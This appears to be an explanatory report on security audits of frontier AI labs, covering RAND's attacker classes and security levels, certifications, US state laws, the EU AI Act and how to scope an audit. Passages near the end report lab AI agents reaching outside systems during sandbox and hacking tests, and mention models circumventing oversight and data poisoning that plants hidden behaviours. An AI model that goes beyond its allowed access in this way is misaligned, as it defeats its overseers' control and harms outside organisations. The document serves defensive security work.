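# Security audits of frontier AI labs: what they cover, who performs them and how findings are shared

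## What a security audit of an AI lab is and which attackers it considers

In a security audit of a frontier AI lab, outsiders use non-public evidence to examine whether the company's defences exist, work and meet a stated standard. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop general-purpose AI models whose performance is at or near the best available. Their most valuable files hold the model weights, the numbers learned in training that encode what a model can do. An audit may also cover research secrets and the internal systems through which a thief, a spy, a dishonest employee or one of the lab's own AI agents could reach the weights or secrets.

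Thieves target a model's weights because they are expensive to produce but can be copied without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

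The thief also escapes the developer's control. A lab that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's servers, and it can't take the copy back. The thief can remove the safety training too, as Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on defences against states, points out in the talk *Security* (2025). RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

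*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that a stolen weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. That person can also apply the technique to every later model.

### Audits, tests, attestations and evaluations

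People in the field use several terms for outside scrutiny, and a buyer who confuses them may pay for the wrong service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Information security is one of four kinds of risk these audits would cover, along with misuse, unintended model behaviour and social harms such as addiction. Suppose a lab claims that its researchers can work with model weights only through an interface that resists copying. Security auditors would review the interface's design, check access logs for people who bypassed it, interview the engineers who maintain it, search the rest of the network for forgotten copies of the weights, and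 compare their findings with the standard the lab has promised to meet.

A penetration test is much narrower. It is an authorised attempt to break into defined systems within an agreed time and scope. Google Cloud, for instance, publishes a table of the services its penetration testing report covers, which in July 2026 included the Gemini app. In a red team exercise, the attackers pursue a goal, such as reaching a model's weights, by any authorised route they can find. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. For example, a lab might give an outside team an ordinary researcher's account and laptop, and two months to smuggle out a dummy weight file.

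An attestation is an independent assessor's formal opinion that stated controls exist and, in some forms, that they worked over a period. One example is the *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It contains an auditor's opinion on whether the security controls for one METR platform were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. The opinion does not cover METR's other systems or whether the controls worked over time.

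A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes access to unreleased models for security and capability evaluations, but its headline could easily lead a reader to conclude that officials had inspected the labs' defences. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had by then completed more than 40 such evaluations.

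Model evaluations are easily confused with security audits, largely because "security" can mean either a model's skill at hacking or a lab's resistance to being hacked. Testers who send a model prompts and score its answers learn nothing about where else the weights are stored. The answers would be the same if a second copy sat on a researcher's laptop, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that labs did sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware. A model can therefore refuse every dangerous request in testing while its developer guards it badly, and a thief can then remove those refusals. Concluding from such tests that a lab is secure would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which someone studies one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Evaluations still matter to the auditor, because a model's capabilities are a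 large part of the reason to guard it heavily.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A lab's security depends on who is attacking it, so an audit can reach a useful conclusion only if it names the attackers it considers. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of Operational Capacity, OC1 to OC5, by how many people and how much time, money and prior access the attacker has. It then defined a matching Security Level for each class, SL1 to SL5. The figures below are rough ceilings for a single operation.

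| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with some professional knowledge, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3 |
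| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A top cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whoever sets a lab's target security level therefore has to judge both what a foreign government can do and how badly it wants that lab's weights.

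RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. The threat model for SL2 therefore leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a lab can reach SL2 without claiming to be protected against its own disgruntled staff.

To decide which measures each level requires, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 attack routes. The experts helped rate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each measure against a route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route, and adjusted the results after further consultation. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it. The definitions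 of the levels are probabilistic. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, while SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by the top class of attacker.

At SL3, the lab assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected foothold and limits what the attacker can do with it. Fewer people can access the weights, they must use interfaces that hinder copying, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the design and code tests the system by attacking it, including by simulating an insider. RAND calls for two independent security layers at this level, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. It also refers to NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

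At SL4, the lab can no longer trust software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, because states hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Hardware now has to limit how fast data can leave the weight store, staff may not bring devices near the store, and the lab adopts confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. The number of independent layers rises to four. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies, and the lab has to comply with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.

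At SL5, the lab keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. Nobody enters unsupervised, hardware and software come from the lab itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret compartmented information. RAND lists eight independent security layers. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart, whose group wants American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, said a year later that the labs were not on track.

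RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. Above that level, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were also divided on whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and on whether limiting how fast data can leave a system is an excellent safeguard or a useless and costly one. A finding that a lab meets SL4 therefore depends a good deal more on whose view of the level the auditor has adopted than a finding that it meets SL2, which has a fairly settled meaning.

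The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND set aside the confidentiality of source code, training data and model architecture, as well as tampering with models and misuse through legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better. They note that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, so a grade is incomplete unless it names the asset. The benchmarks are also not an audit standard. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, describes them as preliminary systems that "roughly achieve" each level. Auditors who use the scale have to decide for themselves what counts as proof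 that a measure works and how many gaps a lab may have before it drops a level.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

A lab asked for evidence of its security will usually start with its certificates. SOC 2 is an attestation in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's description of a system and on its security controls. The company can also choose to include controls for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must satisfy an outside body that it identifies its risks, selects controls to address them, checks its own work and corrects failures.

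The leading labs hold similar certifications and audit reports. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems), along with several certificates for privacy, cloud services and payments. Anthropic reports SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products. Google Cloud's table lists the Gemini app and Gemini Enterprise as in scope for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and Google Cloud separately claims ISO 42001 for Gemini for Google Cloud. xAI states on its *Security* page, last updated in May 2026, that it is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant.

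These certificates are real achievements, and a lab without them should be able to explain why. They show that an outsider has examined the systems they cover and that basics such as access control are probably in order there. They also give customers some evidence about the safety of their data. They do not show that the lab could stop a state attacker, and the most immediate reason is that they cover too few of the lab's systems. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a row for each product the certificates cover, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex. It has no row for the research environment or the clusters on which OpenAI trains new models. RAND counts five settings in which a lab must protect weights (training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation), and a certificate for customer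 products mainly covers public access over the internet.

Another problem is that neither certificate specifies an attacker. Under ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks and picks controls to address them, so a company that has never considered an operation backed by 100 specialists will not pick controls with one in mind. RAND makes a similar complaint about flexible security frameworks in general: organisations that set their own requirements can reach very different conclusions about what robust security takes. Its overviews of the five security levels mention neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001, but they name stricter government standards from SL3 upwards. SL4, for example, calls for FedRAMP High as one item in a long list. OpenAI's versions of ChatGPT and the API for government customers are in scope for FedRAMP Low and Moderate.

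RAND names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. An auditor can save time on the basics by reusing the evidence behind a lab's SOC 2 report, provided the lab shares the full report. OpenAI releases its report on request, and xAI refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to a portal, so most outsiders see only the public claim of compliance.

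### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the law, contract or promise that the lab has to satisfy. The people commissioning it decide which assets, systems and attackers it will cover, choose competent auditors who have no stake in the result, and divide the work between private cybersecurity firms and government agencies. The lab gives the auditors access on terms that keep the audit itself from leaking sensitive information. The auditors examine the evidence, attack the defences, grade their findings and state how confident they are in them. They report in full to those who must act and in less detail to everyone else. The lab fixes the problems and the auditors test again. A serious incident or a major change to the systems starts a new review.

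## Finding out which laws and commitments call for an audit

Many laws and agreements call for frontier AI labs to protect their models, but few require an outsider to check that they do. Of the main ones in the United States and the European Union, only an Illinois statute requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promised to hire external auditors much sooner, though mainly to examine how models behave.

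### The Illinois audit duty

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Calling them audits of models is a little misleading, because the auditors check whether the developer complied with a statute, much of which concerns the company rather than the model.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the developer secures unreleased model weights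 against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

The audit therefore covers security, but the lab sets most of the standard itself. The Act does not specify a level of protection or a class of attacker. It requires the lab to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but does not name any. A lab could pass by promising modest defences and delivering them, but could face a penalty if it promised to stop state-backed groups and fell short. This gives cautious labs a reason to promise little. The auditors must include a detailed assessment of the lab's internal controls, where they can record that a framework is weak, but the Act does not require the lab to strengthen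 it.

The security clause is also narrow, covering unreleased model weights but not algorithmic insights. The Act does not define "unreleased". If customers can use a model only through the developer's servers, its weights are arguably still unreleased, because nobody outside the lab has received them. But a lab could argue that the duty ends when the model launches, so the people commissioning the audit should settle the point in the contract. Another of the ten subjects is the risk from a lab's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, so the audit also covers the lab's own AI agents.

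The auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and explain their methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

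The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit, so a lab may well worry more about publishing a bad report than about the fine.

The Act's rules on reporting incidents leave a gap that makes the audit more important. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's weights, the lab might therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. The state could first learn of the theft from the annual audit, provided that the auditors find it and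 the lab does not redact it.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and was a model for much of the Illinois law. Like that law, it requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, which must cover the security of unreleased model weights. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they don't have to hire anyone to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law". California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

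SB 53 can nevertheless make a voluntary audit compulsory. If a lab writes into the framework that the law requires that outsiders will audit its security every year, it has to keep that promise or risk a penalty. Finding out whether a Californian lab is legally required to have an audit therefore involves reading its framework.

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern auditors. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nothing in the new chapter requires a developer to engage a recognised auditor or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the bill as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, which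 could be misread as an audit mandate.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 1, 2028, a way for auditors to apply for designation as "independent verification organizations". Each designated organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. The law does not require it to send them its audit results. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

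Labs may still have a reason to use the scheme. Under SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The law's definition of an audit covers internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of the model-weight security described in an SB 53 framework would probably qualify.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's SB 53 as a law built on assessment and disclosure, whereas Illinois added independent verification. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the other main duties in Illinois closely track those in California and New York. A lab that operates in all three states could therefore use largely the same framework in each, but only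 Illinois would require an outside audit.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

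1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
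4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers mostly address what a model might do to the outside world. They do not mention stolen weights, spies or dishonest employees. They do cover some lab security, because the defences that keep an AI agent inside its test environment also protect the lab's network. But an auditor could examine everything in the first layer without checking who can copy the weights. The third layer allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so a company might argue that model evaluations satisfy it. A board that wants to know whether a thief could take the weights should add that question to the contract.

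After the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord. According to Reuters, the companies accepted a deadline of December 31, 2026, for setting up their internal teams and appointing outside auditors, whose task is "to monitor model safety". By the same date they are to announce a process for introducing internal controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim for the independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

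A company can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. None of the announced dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditor may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The phrase "model safety" also suggests that the companies and the White House are thinking of model behaviour.

The Accord leaves open most of the practical questions about auditing. The National Law Review points out that it does not set the auditor's qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods or reporting requirements. The government does not select or approve the auditor, and the company does not have to publish the result. The Accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. It creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". No federal agency supervises compliance, and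 there are no penalties.

The Accord still matters. The companies have publicly accepted that an outsider should check their controls and report to directors, and a director who ignored a bad report would struggle to explain that later. The Accord also acknowledges that turning the commitments into law may make sense over time. For now, federal policy on frontier models remains largely voluntary, including under Executive Order 14409, which provides for government scrutiny of models before release.

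### Bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and was still considering several competing proposals in early November. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. It would set uniform national standards for independent audits, transparency and incident reporting, with requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In the Senate, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act,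 according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft of a federal AI safety bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically review each covered developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk listed in the bill, such as a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A company spokesperson said the bill would also require labs to "maintain a robust security program", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. A lab could lose its model weights without creating an imminent risk of mass casualties, so the 72-hour rule might not apply to many serious security findings.

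A federal law could change or displace the Illinois audit before it begins. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Illinois's emergency management agency can also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements if, among other conditions, the federal rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The Accord would be unlikely to qualify, because it has no rules on incident reporting and barely describes the audit.

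In October the president created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report should come in early 2027 and give another sign of federal intentions.

### The European Union's security duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

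The Act does not explain what "adequate" means. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its Safety and Security chapter gives more detail. A company that signs this chapter sets a "security goal", which states the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The named attackers roughly match RAND's OC3 class, which includes crime syndicates and insiders. A company has to plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack, although a lab with a leading model would struggle to argue that no state is interested. The EU chapter is still more specific than the Illinois statute, which leaves the choice of attackers entirely to the developer.

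The chapter includes independent external security reviews among its measures for checking defences, but a company can depart from many of the listed measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives. It does not require a general annual audit by outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the part of the Code on responsibility for managing risk. Signatories must assign someone to assess whether their risk controls are adequate and have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. This can be an internal audit department, an outside firm or both.

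If a signatory commissions an outside security review, the Commission's AI Office may see the result, because the reports companies file on their models should include any available external reviews. Signatories also agree to notify the office of serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt. The EU could therefore learn of a theft that a lab does not have to report in Illinois.

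In August 2026 the Commission requested information about security practices. Such a request is weaker than an audit, since the regulator receives the company's own account of its defences, but the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but that would not be a security audit. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

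### What the labs promise in their own frameworks

Labs began publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that eleven included measures to protect model weights. All twelve had some provision for accountability, but METR counts internal oversight and stated intentions, so a policy can qualify without a firm promise to let outsiders inspect the lab's security.

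OpenAI makes the clearest promise of the three leading labs. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires security controls for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. The controls it describes include regular validation by third-party auditors against relevant standards and the threats OpenAI has identified. Validation against identified threats goes further than a SOC 2 report, which does not address a particular attacker. But the framework sets no timetable, does not name the auditors, and lets OpenAI decide how much of the results to publish.

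Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to test its defences once its models needed stronger protection. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one built around regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Outside experts review these reports in some circumstances. They may well question what Anthropic has written about security, but reviewing a report does not test the defences themselves.

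Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels that draw on RAND's scale and rise with a model's capabilities. These levels would give an auditor a standard to measure against, but the framework does not commit the company to having outsiders regularly confirm that it has reached the recommended level.

In late 2025, labs showed little sign of having gone beyond their promises. Gomez and colleagues found many outside tests of particular models, and the usual security certificates, but little evidence that anyone was checking whether labs complied with their frameworks as a whole. A lab can also rewrite its framework when a commitment becomes inconvenient. State law limits this somewhat. In Illinois, for example, a lab that makes a material change will have to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

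### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must comply | Is lab security in scope? | Must an outsider check? | Who receives the report? | From when? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Partly: containing models, but no mention of stolen weights | Yes, by voluntary promise | Independent board committee | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | No legal penalty |
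| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, every year | State agency, Attorney General and public, with redactions | January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yes, for unreleased weights | No, unless the lab's framework promises it | No audit report required | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
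| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Possibly, where state law requires the controls | No | Under SB 813, state agency and legislature receive reports on methods | SB 813 criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its designation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, in the framework | No | No audit report required | January 1, 2027 | Civil penalties |
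| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models; the Code binds only signatories | Yes, including physical infrastructure | No general annual audit; the Code includes external reviews among its measures | AI Office, where a signatory has an external review | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
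| Labs' own frameworks | The lab that publishes the framework | Yes | OpenAI promises regular audits; Anthropic provides for review of some Risk Reports; Google DeepMind makes no comparable promise | Mainly the lab's own leadership | Already in force | Up to the lab, unless state law makes the promise enforceable |

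## Deciding what the audit must cover

The laws and promises that call for an audit leave most of its scope open, so the people commissioning it have to define the scope themselves. They can start by drafting the sentence the lab hopes to publish at the end, such as "a crime syndicate probably could not steal the weights of our current models". The scope then lists what the auditors must examine before they can endorse that sentence: the assets, the places where each copy or trace of them exists, the people and systems that can reach them, and the most capable class of attacker on RAND's scale that the lab claims to stop. If the list leaves out a copy of the weights, even a careful audit can mislead readers, because a thief could steal that copy.

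### The assets and where they live

A frontier model's weights are stored in files that RAND estimates take up terabytes, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice than it would be for a short document. Finding every copy is harder, because a lab saves intermediate versions during training, makes backups and gives researchers versions to experiment on. Any of these may sit on a less protected server than the finished model. RAND expects a lab at SL2 to keep weights only on servers and to monitor copies across its network. The auditors should run their own search, because the lab's inventory will omit any copy the lab has forgotten.

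Weights in use need separate attention because disk encryption does not protect them once they are in memory, where the chip needs them unencrypted to run the model. The audit should therefore cover the machines that run the model, the staff who administer them, and the software through which researchers and customers send requests. If weights are sent between data centres or to a company that will run the model itself, the audit should also cover the network links and whoever holds the encryption keys.

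Algorithmic insights are scattered across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee in a case about thousands of pages of confidential information on the company's AI technology, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026. In late October a security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a more modest description of the exposed data, saying it included business contacts and basic account records. The audit should cover workplace chat whichever account is right.

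Auditors have to check who can change the training data and code, as well as who can read them. Someone who alters training data may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and someone who alters code can switch off the monitoring that would catch a theft. RAND cites a 2010 report that hackers who broke into Google were able to alter source code. It also notes that labs often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it, which gives them less control over it than over their weights. Even if a lab protects the data from the day it arrives, it can still train on something an attacker planted earlier.

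A lab's SOC 2 report probably covers customer data, but attackers may also be able to use the customer product to reach the rest of the company. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and gained access to some internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. If one audit covers customer accounts and another covers research code, nobody might check whether an attacker can get from one to the other.

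The list of assets ends with the systems that confine the lab's own AI agents. These include sandboxes (sealed environments where researchers test models), the rules that block internet access, the passwords and permissions the agents hold, and the logs of what they do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a sandbox test. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed its sandboxes for security and that employees often modified them without a security test. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

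A lab's partners may run some of these systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, along with problems in how the models behaved. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so an audit confined to systems Anthropic built itself would have missed the misconfiguration.

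The audit's scope should list logs as a separate item. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and it discovered a fourth incident only in August, after it began gathering material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Auditors should check that the lab can produce all the relevant records before they are reassured by what those records contain.

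### Who can reach the assets, and which attackers count

For each asset, the scope should give the number of people with access and the job each group does. The count has to include indirect access. An administrator who can reset a researcher's password can in effect reach whatever the researcher can, and so can an AI agent that works under the researcher's account. The count also has to include suppliers' staff, automated accounts and former staff whose accounts still work.

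The choice of attacker determines which kinds of attack the auditors consider. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the model weights. Eight are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders (OC3) or weaker attackers, but feasible for states. A lab that claims to stop only attackers up to OC3 can leave those eight out, provided it says so.

| RAND's category | Vectors | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
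| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The lab is slow to install a software update, and an attacker uses the flaw that the update fixes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An employee types a password into a fake login page |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A flaw in the login software admits someone who has no password |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
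| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A rival trains its own model on the answers of the lab's public model |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | A spy taps a communication line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An intruder talks his way past the guard at a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | An attacker breaks into a company whose software the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign agency pays an engineer for help |

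A real operation usually combines several vectors, so an audit that leaves out one category can miss the step that makes the rest possible. It is tempting to stop at the first four categories, because a lab's IT department will have good evidence on them. RAND's experts also agreed most about those four. Their views on spying, break-ins, suppliers and recruited staff varied widely, though they broadly agreed that insiders pose a serious risk. Some physical attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device.

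RAND's list omits the poisoning of training data because thieves are less likely to need it, so auditors must add tampering themselves. Its feasibility scores also describe a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. If a lab attracts many attempts, one is more likely to succeed, though the lab may also have better defences than that company. RAND thinks its scores may understate the threat, partly because the most capable attackers often go undetected for years.

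### Know-how and its five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted this framework to algorithmic insights in July 2026, drawing on 20 experts. They kept the nine categories and listed 44 vectors. They describe six as specific to insights:

- approaches to former employees
- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation (elicitation)
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance inside them
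- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

Besides adding these six vectors, the new list splits some of the older ones and has no separate entry for others, such as password cracking. Auditors who cover both weights and know-how should therefore work from both lists.

The experts ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion, as the most serious threat. The study also lists employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences or parties as a major risk. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and approaching former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

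The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, follow the pattern of the levels for weights, and each also requires the measures of the corresponding weight level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on important devices |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for people who leave |
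| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal sensitivity labels; separate compartments with access lists; an insider-threat programme; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | State-backed groups in standard operations | Encryption between compartments; soundproof rooms; strict travel rules; no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere |
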